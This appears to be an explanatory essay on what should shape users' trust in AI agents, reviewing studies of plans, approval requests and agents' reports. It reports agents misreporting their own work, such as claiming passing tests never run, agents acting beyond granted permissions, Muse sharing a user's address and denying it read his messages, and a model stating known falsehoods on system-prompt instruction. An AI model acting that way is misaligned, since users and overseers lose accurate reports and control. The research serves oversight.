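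In the first experiment, the researchers randomly chose 100 of 622 newly listed packages to receive GitHub stars. Acquaintances starred all 100, and the researchers also bought 50 stars for each of 25 of them. Packages starred only by acquaintances gained a median of 20 stars, and those that also received bought stars gained a median of 69, while the typical package in the comparison group had none. Over the following months, the researchers found no detectable effect on downloads.

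In the second, they downloaded each of 4,823 packages 100 times and compared them with 19,142 others. A month later, the median download count was 75 higher for the packages they had downloaded. If the higher count had attracted people, this gap would have widened, but it stayed about the same for four months. The results for average downloads are much less certain, because a few very popular packages dominate the average.

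These findings don't necessarily contradict the reports about ClawHub. Shen and colleagues deliberately kept their changes too small to put a package on GitHub's list of trending projects, whereas Silverfort used a false count to move a skill to the top of the search results. Popularity figures may therefore influence people mainly by determining what they see first, and less by persuading those already looking at the product.

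Programmers may also be less influenced by popularity than other people, because they can inspect the code and a bad choice creates work for them. Shen and colleagues contrast their results with an earlier experiment in an artificial music market, where showing download counts made the higher-ranked songs more successful. They also warn that false counts may have more influence when an AI agent selects the software and a person hardly checks it.

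Two experiments suggest that endorsement affects people's trust in AI or other algorithms. In *Willingness to Use Algorithms Varies with Social Information* (2024), 254 people forecast a share price and chose whether their bonus would depend on their own forecasts or a computer's. All learned how accurate the computer had been. Some also learned that 36% of an earlier group had used it, and the others learned that 71% had.

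Among people who saw the lower figure, 52% chose the computer, compared with 65% of those who saw the higher one. The 13-point difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.030), but with a sample of this size the true effect could be from about 1 to 25 points.

Following the crowd helped here, because the computer's forecasts were off by 9% on average and those of people who relied on themselves by 19%. But the crowd figures were unrelated to this accuracy. The study got both figures from one pilot survey by dividing its 29 respondents according to how much they liked dealing with technology. The computer was the same in both conditions, so a high figure could just as easily have encouraged people to use an inaccurate one.

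In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) separated popularity from quality more directly. They asked 4,927 Americans to rate answers from Google's AI search to questions such as how often adults need vaccines. Some answers appeared with the percentage of users who had supposedly found them helpful, drawn at random from either 65% to 95% or 5% to 35%. High percentages increased trust and low ones reduced it, even though the percentages had nothing to do with the answers.

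Advice about a particular decision can also change reliance without improving calibration. In *Does More Advice Help?* (2024), people saw second opinions from peers alongside an AI model's prediction. They relied on the model less, and the more the peers disagreed with it, the more their reliance fell. Because it fell whether the model was right or wrong, the peers' opinions made people more cautious in general but didn't help them identify the predictions they should have rejected.

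### When advice helps

A recommendation is more informative if the adviser would have noticed a failure. Suppose that 80% of errands of some kind succeed, and a friend says that hers went well. If she notices only 30% of failures, she would say the same after 70% of failed errands. Her report then raises the probability that her errand succeeded from 80% to only 85%:

0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 0.85

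If she had checked the work carefully enough to catch 90% of failures, the same report would raise the probability to 98%, so it helps to ask how she checked the work.

A friend's experience also has to resemble the task in question. If she has compared twenty flight bookings with the airline's confirmations, she can give good advice about flight bookings but may know nothing about how the agent bargains. She may also have set up the agent differently, as Robb's case and Hagar's experiment with memories suggest.

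Finally, an adviser has to report failures as well as successes. Almost any agent succeeds sometimes, so it helps to ask how many errands the adviser gave it and what went wrong. Several such accounts are more useful if people reached them independently. If five friends installed an agent after watching the same video, their recommendations add little to the video unless each friend checked how the agent handled their own errands. Those separate checks provide evidence that is hidden in a cascade, where people copy earlier choices.

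One detailed report of a failure can be more useful than a high popularity count. Prospective Muse users who read Robb's account learned that "allow always" could cover a message containing their home address, so they could check that setting. Even a very high download count would not have prompted them to do so.

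## How interface design changes trust

After people install an agent, they mostly see its interface, such as its messages, a progress display, and perhaps a plan or a request for permission. Each of these elements can raise or lower their trust. To judge whether one of these elements should affect their trust, users can ask whether it would look different if the agent were doing the job badly.

Suppose an agent succeeds at 80% of errands. If the same animation plays during every errand, seeing it leaves the chance of success at 80%. If an airline's email showing the right date follows 99% of successful bookings and 5% of failed ones, receiving it raises the chance to about 99%.

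| Design element | What determines it | Does it change when the agent works badly? |
|---|---|---|
| Fluent language | The model's training | Hardly, since a wrong plan can read as well as a right one |
| Human-like persona | The designers' choice | No |
| Progress display | A timer, or the agent's actual steps | Only if it follows the actual steps |
| Stated confidence | The model's output | Only if confidence matches the success rate |
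| Plan shown in advance | The model's output for this task | Often, but the flaw can be hard to see |
| Approval request | A fixed rule, or the model's own doubt | Its details may, but under a fixed rule its frequency hardly does |
| Undo | What the connected services allow | No, but it limits the loss |

### Visible effort

Researchers tested progress displays long before the current AI agents. For *The Labor Illusion* (2011), Buell and Norton built simulated travel websites that gave every participant the same flights at the same prices. In one experiment, 266 people searched for a trip. Some got the results at once, while the others waited 10 to 60 seconds. During the wait, they saw either a plain progress bar or the same bar with a changing list of the sites the service was searching and the fares it had found.

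Participants then answered four questions about the service's value, such as whether it was high quality and what they would pay for it. Among those who waited, the average score on a 7-point scale was 5.36 with the list and 4.96 with the bar alone.

Some people even preferred a slower site to an instant one. Another 118 participants each used one site that answered instantly and one that made them wait, then chose between them. When the slower site showed the work it was doing, 62% preferred it after a 30-second wait and 63% after a one-minute wait. When it showed only a progress bar, 42% preferred it after 30 seconds and 23% after a minute.

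The display might have worked by teaching people how much the site was doing. To test this, Buell and Norton ran a third experiment with 143 people and briefly showed some of them a list of about 100 sites that the service would search.

| What participants saw | Sites they thought it had searched | Perceived value, 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Instant results | 19 | 4.76 |
| List of sites, then instant results | 25 | 4.97 |
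| 30 seconds of progress bar | 21 | 3.82 |
| List of sites, then 30 seconds of progress bar | 53 | 4.49 |
| 30 seconds of visible work | 28 | 5.13 |

Compared with people who watched the service work, those who saw the list before waiting thought it had searched nearly twice as many sites, but they valued it less. Buell and Norton attribute the effect of visible work to gratitude. People who watched the search felt that the website had made more effort for them, and those who felt this were more grateful and gave higher ratings. These answers all came from one questionnaire, so the order of cause and effect among them is less certain than the effect of the display itself.

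In another experiment, with 116 participants, the service searched either 3 sites or 36. Participants noticed the difference, but it did not significantly affect their ratings. The display raised ratings again. With the display, the average rating was 4.65 for 3 sites and 5.16 for 36, so the experiment may have been too small to detect a modest effect of the number of sites searched.

Buell and Norton measured how much people valued a service, not how much they trusted it, and the participants had no money at stake in the flights. Their results still show that people can think better of a service because they watched it work, even when it found them nothing better. A display of an agent's real steps can be more informative, but only if people can find errors in it. An agent looks just as busy when it is making a mistake, such as comparing hotels in the wrong city.

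### Explanations and stated confidence

Social psychologists have found that people comply more often with a request that comes with a reason, even if the reason is empty, as in "May I go first, because I need to go first?" An explanation seems to offer more than an animation because it gives a reason for a decision, but it may similarly gain trust even when that reason is empty.

Eiband, Buschek and colleagues looked for a similar effect with software in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019). Thirty people used a prototype that made nutrition recommendations in a laboratory. One group received no explanations, one received real explanations, and one received "placebic" explanations, which looked like explanations but conveyed no information. The placebic explanations produced about as much trust as the real ones.

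Eiband and colleagues say only that empty explanations "may" have this effect, and their caution is appropriate because the sample was small. If each group had ten people, the study would have had a good chance of detecting a difference between two groups only if it was very large, about 1.3 standard deviations or more. The study therefore suggests that an empty explanation can raise trust, but not that it works as well as a real one.

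*Explaining the Unexplainable* (2024) tested how explanations affect trust in an unreliable system whose results people could hardly judge. In the online study of 162 people, participants who received potentially misleading explanations trusted the system significantly more than those who saw only its predictions. Someone whose agent searches for hotels is in much the same position if they can't tell which rooms it overlooked. A few sentences about why the agent chose a particular room could reassure them without giving them any way to check the choice.

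Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2019) warn in *Dark Patterns of Explainability, Transparency, and User Control for Intelligent Systems* that designers could use explanations and controls to deceive users for someone else's benefit.

Agents can also state how confident they are, for example by writing that they are 90% sure they found the cheapest fare. This is useful if they are right about nine times in ten when they write it. A user could check by counting the agent's failures, but missing some would make the agent seem more accurate than it is. Suppose the agent always says it is 90% sure but is right only 70% of the time, and the user notices a third of its failures. The user will see failures in 10% of errands, which matches the agent's stated confidence.

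### Plausible plans

A plan shows the user what an agent intends to do on a particular task while the user can still change it. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) tested whether such plans help people decide when to trust an agent. They recruited 347 people online to work on six everyday tasks in a simulated environment. They analyzed data from 248 of them, after excluding people who failed attention checks and four who produced mostly poor plans. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model now several generations old. The agent wrote a plan, then turned each main step into one action, such as buying currency.

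About half of the participants could edit the plan by adding, deleting, rewriting or splitting steps, while the rest had to accept it. Within each half, about half could supervise the execution by approving each action, giving the agent feedback, or replacing the action with one of their own. This produced four groups of 60 to 64 people.

Participants said whether they trusted each plan to lead to a correct outcome. Three plans were sound and three had a flaw. The table shows how many people trusted the plans when they couldn't change anything, and how often the tasks ended correctly with and without their involvement.

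| Task | Plan | Trusted the plan | Correct with no user involvement | Correct with editing and supervision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 89% | 0% | 13% |
| Pay a credit card bill | Flawed | 79% | 78% | 75% |
| Book a TV repair | Flawed | 90% | 44% | 52% |
| Set alarms | Sound | 94% | 95% | 82% |
| Book flights | Sound | 87% | 98% | 90% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Sound | 81% | 6% | 22% |

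On average, these people trusted the flawed plans 86% of the time and the sound ones 87% of the time. He and colleagues counted trust as calibrated when someone trusted a sound plan or distrusted a flawed one. All four groups scored about 50%, no better than chance. Being able to edit plans didn't significantly improve this score on any task, and it lowered the score on the alarm task.

However, the score is based on the quality of the plan, not on the outcome. Someone who trusted the flawed credit card plan was usually right about the outcome. Trusting the sound plan for the Japan trip counted as calibrated, although the agent almost always got the trip wrong without help. The currency exchange is the clearest case of misplaced trust, because most people trusted a plan that never worked unless someone changed it.

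In that task, the user wanted to buy 10,000 euros and sell 5,000 dollars. The plan combined two actions in one step, but the software could perform only one action per step, so the agent missed a transaction. A tutorial had explained this rule, but to spot the problem, participants had to think about how the software would process the plan as well as whether the plan made sense. The plans were neatly organized and covered most of what the user asked for. One participant wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)."

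A clear, orderly plan is some evidence that a person has thought a task through, but a language model can write an equally orderly plan that contains a serious mistake. He and colleagues suggest that the flawed plans misled people because they looked plausible, although they didn't test this by varying how well the plans were written. The flawed plans were also all for the tasks that people in a pilot study had considered riskier, so the experiment can't fully separate the effects of risk and plan quality.

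Involving users helped with some tasks and harmed others. Of the 121 people who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one, and some of them made sound plans worse. When the agent executed the alarm task automatically, letting people edit the plan first lowered the share of correct outcomes from 95% to 75%. Supervision helped most with the trip to Japan, where the agent tended to choose an itinerary that conflicted with the request, but more than three quarters of the people who reviewed each action still ended up with a wrong result.

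Average accuracy across all six tasks ranged from 47% to 56%, with no significant difference between the groups. But involvement increased people's mental workload and reduced their confidence. So when Claude Code users frequently reject plans, it shows that they exercise judgement, but not that they reject the right plans.

The plans did contain useful information. The agent completed only 1.8% of tasks correctly when the plan was of low quality, compared with about 67% when it was of the highest quality. The agent still got 235 of the 717 tasks with a top-rated plan wrong, nearly always because it filled in a detail incorrectly or failed to produce a valid action.

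Current agents would probably make far fewer mistakes on these tasks, so trusting their plans would be more reasonable on average. But fewer mistakes wouldn't by themselves help people recognize the plans that are still wrong.

### What an approval request reveals

A request for approval concerns one action that the agent is about to take. If the request includes details, such as the recipient and wording of a message, the user can stop a mistake before it does harm. For example, a user can easily refuse a request to book a flight for the wrong day.

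Approval requests don't show what the agent does without asking. A user who approves three purchases in an evening learns about those purchases, but not about the sellers the agent contacted or the offers it turned down. A request may also leave out a relevant alternative, such as an equally good hotel room at a lower price.

When a fixed rule makes an agent ask for approval, the number of requests is also a poor guide to the quality of its work. An agent that has to ask before every purchase will ask just as often when it shops badly, although its user may take the questions as a sign of care. Requests would be more informative if the agent asked when it was unsure, provided it could tell when it was likely to be wrong.

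Frequent requests easily become routine. Suppose a user gets 20 requests a day and one in 200 is harmful. If they approve everything without reading it, they will be right 99.5% of the time and will approve a harmful request about once every ten days. They may not notice the harm, so they get little feedback that would teach them to read more carefully. Anthropic's paid testers were also less likely to refuse a dangerous command after many prompts.

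In the experiment by He and colleagues, 114 of the 124 participants who supervised the execution changed at least one action. Together they specified an action themselves 445 times and gave feedback before an action 91 times. But they had only six tasks, the agent made many mistakes, a tutorial had just taught them how to step in, and they earned a £0.05 bonus for each correct result. They had more reason to stay alert than someone who has approved an agent's requests every day for months.

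### Asking first or acting alone

Whether an agent asks before acting can affect trust even if the action is correct. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) studied this in agents that start useful work before anyone requests it. The 30 participants were students and professionals familiar with language models and agents. Each read four logs of a simulated week in which an agent scheduled study sessions, bought groceries, arranged deliveries or prepared a workshop.

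The outcomes were always correct, but the logs differed in whether the agent followed the user's wishes about approval. In one log, the agent always did. In another, it kept asking although the user had told it to go ahead, and in a third, it kept acting although the user had told it to ask. The remaining log mixed good and bad behaviour.

In an example from the questionnaire, a user taking a language class tells the agent, "Always get my confirmation before you add any review session or reminder." On Day 2, the agent proposes a 15-minute session and waits for approval. On Day 4, it adds a session and a reminder without asking, then tells the user. The new session doesn't conflict with anything in the calendar.

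Participants imagined being the user and rated their trust from 1 to 5 at Days 2, 4 and 7.

| The agent's behaviour at two successive ratings | Average change in trust |
|---|---|
| Followed the user's wishes both times | +0.17 |
| Followed them, then ignored them | −1.86 |
| Ignored them, then followed them | +1.27 |
| Ignored them both times | −0.44 |

When an agent followed the user's wishes, ignored them once and then followed them again, average trust started at 4.43 but recovered only to 3.43. Participants nevertheless rated its last action as appropriate (4.71).

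Oh and colleagues conclude that trust can be easier to lose than to rebuild. This can be reasonable, because one later success may not make up for a breach. Suppose we use Jøsang and Ismail's beta score to measure how reliably an agent follows instructions about approval. One success gives a score of 0.67, a breach lowers it to 0.50, and another success raises it only to 0.60, which is still lower than before the breach.

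An agent's pattern of asking is better evidence of whether it follows instructions than of whether it does the work well. Oh and colleagues tested 23 combinations of models and harnesses in simulated scenarios. The agents' scores for work quality correlated only weakly (r = 0.34) with how often they asked or acted as the user preferred, so a user who takes careful asking as a sign of competence will often be wrong.

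Unnecessary questions can also reduce trust. After an agent sought approval even though the user had told it not to, one participant wrote, "I stopped trusting it after it asked the user again twice." But people objected more to unauthorized action. In a separate comparison, they chose between an agent whose work had small gaps and one that did complete work but ignored the user's wishes about approval. When the user required approval, 68.3% chose the agent that asked, despite the gaps. When the user had told the agent to go ahead, only 15.0% chose the agent with the gaps, and the rest accepted an unnecessary question to get complete work.

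Frequent requests for permission may win users' trust at first, so developers who want people to trust their agents have a reason to make the agents ask too often rather than too seldom. But the extra requests also make users more likely to stop reading them.

The ratings may overstate how strongly people would react in everyday use. In the questionnaire, participants were told when the agent had acted without asking, reminded of their previous rating and asked whether the agent's choice was appropriate. The agent in the language-class example also reported its breach. In everyday use, an unauthorized action can't lower a person's trust if they never discover it.

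### Personas and agents modelled on a person

An agent's personality may have nothing to do with how well it works. Muse's mascot, Jolly, looks just as friendly whether the agent gets a good price or gives the user's address to a stranger. One participant in the study by He and colleagues found the agent "very robotic, which makes it difficult to trust." A warmer tone might have led that participant to trust the agent more without making it more accurate.

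*From Role to Person* (Andersson and Elmqvist, 2026) cites earlier research showing that people apply social rules to machines, knowingly or not. It is about "twin agents", which represent a real person's knowledge, views and communication style to colleagues when that person is unavailable. A twin agent might answer questions about a project while the engineer in charge is away. Colleagues who have learned to trust the engineer may then trust the agent for the same reason, although her record is not evidence of how accurately it represents her. Andersson and Elmqvist base this argument on discussions about the design of a system and have not yet tested it.

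Suppose the twin tells a colleague that the engineer would reject a cheaper supplier, and this surprises him. The twin may have incomplete information about her views, or he may not know them as well as he thought. The language model may also have invented the answer. He can't tell from the answer which explanation is correct. Andersson and Elmqvist argue that he also can't learn when the twin is likely to be wrong, because he has no independent access to what the engineer thinks.

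This seems too strong if the colleague can ask the engineer when she returns. But he would also have to ask about answers that seemed right, which would take up some of the time the twin was meant to save. He may hesitate to question the twin if it feels like questioning the engineer. Andersson and Elmqvist suggest that a twin should distinguish what the person wrote from what it has inferred, and show the document behind an answer where there is one. The colleague could then check the document himself, though he would still have to decide how far to trust the inferences.

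They also say that a twin should never impersonate the person or act on their behalf. Muse came close to doing both when it wrote to the keyboard's buyer from Robb's account, and the buyer blamed Robb for the missed pickup.

### Undo

An undo button can make it more reasonable to delegate to an agent because it reduces what the user could lose, but it doesn't show how reliable the agent is. Someone can sensibly let an agent of unknown quality rearrange their calendar if they can restore the old version, but it would be a mistake to conclude from this that the agent is good enough to send their email.

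Some actions are much harder to reverse than others. The user in the example from Oh and colleagues can delete an unwanted review session in seconds. Robb couldn't take back his address once buyers had it, and Andrew's agent couldn't restore the stranger's place in the gym class.

Undo also helps only if the user notices the problem in time. If an agent fails at 10% of its errands and the user notices and reverses 30% of those failures, 7% of all errands remain wrong, even if every failure was reversible.

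## The agent's own report of its work

Users often learn about a problem from the agent itself. Muse told Robb about the man outside his building, and Andrew's agent told him that it had cancelled a stranger's place in a gym class. But Robb did not know at the time that Muse was giving out his address, and it is hard to tell from an agent's message whether it leaves something out.

### Written by the system that did the work

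The language model that does an agent's work also writes the report on it. The model determines what the report includes, and a mistake in the work can also make the report wrong. If an agent misreads "the 4th" as "the 14th", it will book the wrong flight and then report that it booked the date the user asked for. A fuel gauge, by comparison, measures one quantity by a mechanism that engineers fixed in advance. It can also be wrong, but its errors don't depend on how well the driver planned the journey, and a mechanic can test it against a known amount of fuel.

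An agent's judgement about what matters also affects its report. If it does not classify an address as sensitive, it has no reason to point out in its summary that it sent one. Users may therefore hear least about the actions on which they and the agent would disagree.

In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) point out that theories of trust in automation, including Lee and See's, assume a display that someone designed. They measured how much users learn when the agent writes its own account of its work instead.

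### How much of the log reaches the report

Their data came from SWE-chat, a public collection of coding-agent sessions that developers agreed to share. It contains 5,851 sessions with 355,942 tool calls, and 83% of the sessions used Claude Code. A session can leave three records:

- The plan is what the agent says it will do, either in prose or in a task list.
- The log lists the tool calls the agent made. The surrounding software records them, so the model does not compose this account.
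- The report is the agent's final message to the user.

A language model divided the plans and reports into separate steps and claims. Software then matched each claim to at most one action in the log, with a language model deciding the cases that fixed rules could not. Omission is the share of actions that no claim matched:

omission = 1 − (actions matched by a claim) / (all actions in the log)

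In the 5,115 sessions with both a report and a log, the report left out an average of 90.6% of the agent's actions.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also gave a language model only the report and asked it to list the types of action the report implied, such as reading a file or running a command. They told it not to add actions that merely seemed likely. They compared the list with the log using F1, a score that combines how much of the list was right with how much of the log it covered. The average score was 0.20, where 1 is a perfect reconstruction.

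The omission and F1 figures largely reflect how short the reports were relative to the sessions. The median session had 59 actions and the median report had four claims. Since each claim can match only one action, a report with four accurate claims about 59 actions omits at least 55 of them, a rate of 0.93. If each claim matched a different action, the report's F1 would be 0.13 (2 × 4 / (4 + 59)), close to the actual median of 0.14. A claim such as "I updated all twelve pages" would count as covering one action, although it accounts for twelve.

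The reports tell users little about how the agent worked, and about as little when the work had problems. Omission was about 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, a difference so small that the paper's abstract treats it as none. Users therefore can't judge the quality of the work by how much detail the report gives.

### Harmless and harmful omissions

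One objection is that a summary has to leave things out, since a report listing all 59 actions would save the reader no time.

An omission from an agent's report matters if the user would have objected to the omitted action. Suppose an agent in Muse's position writes, "Keyboard sold for CA$15. The buyer will collect it between 8 and 10 tonight." Both sentences could be true, but they leave out that the agent exchanged greetings with the buyer and that it sent the seller's address to everyone who made an offer. The seller won't miss hearing about the greetings, but he would have wanted to stop the agent from sharing his address so widely.

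The omission score doesn't show whether a report mentions the actions a user would object to. If one of 59 actions is objectionable, a report with four claims gets 0.93 whether or not it mentions that action. A more useful measure would be the share of objectionable actions that reports mention, but researchers would have to find out what each user objects to.

Irreversible actions could serve as a rough substitute for actions the user needed to know about. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich identified 1,148 commands that matched a pattern for irreversible actions, such as deleting a folder and its contents, but they don't say how many of these the agents mentioned in their reports. Their study therefore shows that reports leave out most actions, but not how often they leave out something the user needed to know.

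### When the work departs from the plan

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tested whether reports describe what the agent planned rather than what it did. They sorted the steps in the plan, the log and the report into six types, including reading, writing, executing commands and using the network, and compared the order of these types across the three records.

LCS (longest common subsequence) is the largest number of steps that two records share in the same order, even if other steps come in between. |P| and |R| are the numbers of steps in the plan and the report.

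divergence = 1 − LCS(P, L) / |P|

repair = LCS(R, P) / |R| − LCS(R, L) / |R|

Divergence is 0 if the agent carried out every planned type of step in order. The repair index is positive if the report fits the plan better than the log, and negative if it fits the log better.

Suppose an agent plans to read some code, fix a bug, run the tests, update the instructions and build the program. Instead, it reads the code, searches the web for the error message, fixes the bug and updates the instructions.

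| Record | Steps | Fit with plan | Fit with log | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | read, write, execute, write, execute | | | |
| Log | read, network, write, write | | | |
| Report A: fixed, tested, updated, built | write, execute, write, execute | 4/4 | 2/4 | +0.50 |
| Report B: read, searched, fixed, updated | read, network, write, write | 3/4 | 4/4 | −0.25 |

The log contains three of the five planned steps in order, so divergence is 1 − 3/5, or 0.4. Report A describes the plan, including tests the agent never ran, while Report B describes what the agent did.

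In the real sessions, agents abandoned an average of 28% of their planned steps. Their reports did not generally fit the plan better than the log. The median repair index was zero, and the index was positive in 38.7% of the 2,327 sessions with all three records. But the index tended to be higher when divergence was greater, with a Spearman correlation of 0.55 on a scale from −1 to 1. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich conclude that when agents abandon a plan, their reports drift back towards it.

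Part of this correlation follows from the formulas. If the log contains every planned step in order, anything the report shares with the plan also appears in the log, so the repair index can't be positive. Each planned step missing from the log raises the maximum possible index. With two steps missing, as in the example, a report with four claims can reach 2/4 at most, which is Report A's score. The index would probably rise with divergence to some extent even if agents ignored their plans when writing reports. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found nearly the same relationship after adjusting for the lengths of the records, but that adjustment doesn't remove the part that comes from the formulas.

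The software also classified claims by their wording, so it may have counted an honest "I have not run the tests" as a mention of running them. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich say that the result does not establish intent or show that the reports were wrong about outcomes. Given the 38.7%, a report that closely follows the plan is still poor evidence that the agent followed it.

### Claims without a matching action

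Some individual claims had nothing in the log to support them. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked these by hand:

| Claim in the report | What the log contained | Supported? |
|---|---|---|
| "All tests pass." | Searches through the test files, but no test run | No |
| "Pushed changes to remote, synced with local." | Edits and a status check, but no upload | No |
| "Created PR #117." | Commands that inspected earlier test results, but none that created the proposed change | No |
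| "Committed merge resolution." | Commands that merged, saved and uploaded the code | Yes |

An unsupported claim may still be true. If an agent reports that tests passed when it never ran them, the code might well pass, but the developer would wrongly believe that the agent had tested it. A personal agent could make the same kind of mistake by writing that a hotel has agreed to a late arrival when the agent has only sent the request.

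Claims about outcomes, such as passing tests, made up 32% of all claims. These are the claims users most need to check, but a list of actions often can't confirm them. To check "All tests pass", a developer needs the result of the test run as well as an entry showing that the tests ran.

### Lenient judges

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's software classified 35.3% of all claims as unsupported, but they draw no conclusions from this figure because a model decided more than half of the verdicts, and they found it unreliable. They hand-coded 99 of the claims it had judged, without seeing its answers, and found support in the log for 36, whereas the model had found support for 66.

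The model and the hand coding agreed on 55 claims. Given how often each found support, they would have agreed on about 45 by chance. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 meaning none and 1 meaning perfect agreement:

(55 − 45) / (99 − 45) ≈ 0.185

In 37 of the 44 disagreements, the model's verdict was more favorable to the agent than the human coder's, so the 35.3% figure is more likely to be too low than too high. The hand-coded sample can't give a better estimate, because the researchers selected claims from each of the model's verdict categories and included none that the rules had decided.

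Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, had people check complete reports instead. One researcher compared each of 435 SWE-chat reports with the records of the preceding work, and another verified the results. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports (37%), and three or more in 57.

Agents that made false claims had often done real work. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but had uploaded the code to the wrong place. Another reported that a new version of a service was running properly, but the health check that passed was for the old version. A developer who checked the test results or the service's health would have found nothing wrong.

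Yang and colleagues then tested whether a recent model, GPT-6 Astra, could find the same errors. When they gave it the records and asked only whether it could find any unfaithful claims, it missed 40% of those the researchers had marked. With instructions based on common types of misreporting, it missed 13%, and 91% of its flags were correct. The researchers acknowledge that their labels may share some errors with this detector, so its real performance could be worse. The comparison still suggests that users who ask a second model "Is this report accurate?" will get a much less thorough check than the model could provide.

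Lenient judges could also make future reports worse if developers use them in training. Yang and colleagues cite a system that learned to add assurances of success to its output, which raised its scores from a model judge without making it more accurate. Penalizing only false claims could instead teach an agent to report less. Yang and colleagues therefore suggest comparing overstated, accurate and overly cautious reports of the same work, so that an agent gains nothing by withholding what it achieved.

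### What developers noticed

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search 20,574 coding sessions, including SWE-chat's, for moments when a developer corrected the agent or pushed back. They found 16,118 such episodes, and in 22.6% of them the agent had misreported the status of its own work.

In one session, a developer asked an agent to go through a task again, item by item, and confirm that everything was complete and working. The agent gave a second self-report, saying that it had reviewed everything and that ten out of ten parts were in place. The developer found the fault only by trying the feature, which returned an error because the database lacked a required column.

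The 22.6% is a share of the problems developers raised, not of all reports. It amounts to about 3,600 episodes, or fewer than one for every five sessions. Yang and colleagues found false or unsupported claims in 37% of reports, even though they checked only one report per session. Developers therefore probably leave many such claims unchallenged, but the two studies used different sessions and definitions, so their figures can't be combined to calculate the share that developers notice.

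Misreporting made up a growing share of developers' objections between February 2025 and April 2026, but objections as a whole became less common, so false reports did not necessarily become more frequent. The increase in share was not statistically significant within either of the two kinds of coding tool that Tang and colleagues compared.

An agent's report of a problem may deserve more trust than its report of success. *AgentSWE* (2026) tested coding agents on building and improving other agents, then compared the agents' final reports with the records of their work. The records contradicted nine reports, and in all nine the agent had claimed that the work was complete. They contradicted none of the 21 reports in which the agent admitted failure or partial completion. With only 21 such reports, their true error rate could still be as high as 13%.

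An agent's report of success adds little if the agent would also report success after most failures. An admission of failure is much stronger evidence if the agent hardly ever makes one after succeeding. Andrew had good reason to believe his agent when it told him about the cancelled place, but that doesn't give him equally good reason to believe it when it reports that all went well.

### From coding to personal errands

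All of these studies concern coding agents, and several use the same collection of sessions. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich looked for comparable data on other kinds of work, but one collection they examined contained only actions and screen positions, and nothing the agent had written.

Self-reports might be more complete for personal errands because many errands take fewer actions. A four-sentence message can cover a restaurant booking far better than an afternoon of programming. But a traveller can't check "I found the best available room" as easily as a programmer can check code, and may never open a log or know which entries to look for. The 37% found in coding reports is therefore not an estimate for Muse or any other personal agent.

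### What system cards measure

AI developers test some of this themselves and publish the results in system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks. In May 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.8 was much less likely than any of its earlier models to leave flawed code unreported. In September, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model. Their *System Card* (2026) reports that, in an automated audit, the model was less likely than previous models to falsely claim that it had completed a task.

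*Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), an article by the digital agency Digital Applied, gives figures from the system card for Fable 5, an earlier model. It reports that 4.6% of Fable 5's summaries of coding work were dishonest, compared with 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In Anthropic's test of this kind, the model summarizes a prepared record of coding work containing failures that a user would probably miss, such as failed tests. The score shows how often the model discloses failures already in the record. It is less useful for judging reports from an agent that uploads its work to the wrong place without noticing.

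The improvement could still be large. The developers in SWE-chat shared their sessions between January and April 2026, before Anthropic released any of these newer models, so the 37% may be too high for the latest agents. But the system cards come from Anthropic, which sells the models, and their tests don't measure how often false claims occur in ordinary use.

But Anthropic also reports in the September card that the new model was more willing than its recent predecessors to state things it knew to be false when a system prompt told it to and it judged the harm to be low. A system prompt contains standing instructions, usually from the company that built the product, and users normally don't see it. For example, a travel company could instruct its agent to describe a partner's hotel as the best match even when it isn't. If the agent complied, its report would mislead the user even though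 the model had made no mistake about what it had done.

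## What an action log records and when it counts as evidence

When Jason Aten asked Muse how it knew about a conversation in his text messages, it answered that its Mac app could read incoming notifications and denied having access to his chat history. Aten then found that the app was syncing his Messages database and had reached row 187,462, according to Tom's Hardware's *Meta's Muse AI agent accused of accessing sensitive user data*. The row number was better evidence than Muse's answer because ordinary software had recorded it while copying the messages, but the number did not show how the app had gained access to the database.

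An action log, which the surrounding software writes as the agent works, is a fuller record of the same kind. If the agent books the wrong date, the log will contain the date it sent to the airline, even if the agent reports a different one.

### The log of an invented sale

Suppose a seller called Nina tells her agent, "Sell my desk for at least $40, and mark it as sold once you have a buyer." She has also let it read messages, answer buyers and edit listings without asking each time. Its log for one evening might look like this:

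| Entry | Time | Tool | Arguments | Result | Permission used | Instruction served |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18:02:10 | Read messages | Listing: desk | Dana offers $40 and asks where to come | Read messages | Sell the desk |
| 2 | 18:02:16 | Send message | To: Dana. "Yes, $40 is fine. 14 Elm Street." | Delivered | Answer buyers | Sell the desk |
| 3 | 18:20:41 | Read messages | Listing: desk | Dana will come between 7 and 8. Omar asks where the desk is | Read messages | Sell the desk |
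| 4 | 18:20:47 | Send message | To: Omar. "14 Elm Street." | Delivered | Answer buyers | Sell the desk |
| 5 | 18:20:49 | Edit listing | Status: sold | Error: no response | Edit listings | Mark it as sold |
| 6 | 18:21:03 | Edit listing | Status: sold | Done | Edit listings | Mark it as sold |

The agent then writes to Nina, "I've sold the desk to Dana for $40. She'll collect it between 7 and 8." This is accurate, but Nina has to read the log to learn that the agent also gave her address to Omar, who isn't buying the desk. She can also see in the log that both messages relied on her permission to answer buyers, so she knows which setting to change.

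The log doesn't show why the agent answered Omar as it did. Some logs include the reasoning that a model writes before it acts, but that is again the model's own account. Nina also can't find out whether someone would have paid $50 the next morning, because the agent stopped looking at 18:02. The log has no entry for looking up Dana's rating. If the log is complete, Nina can conclude that the agent never checked the rating, but she can't tell what it would have found.

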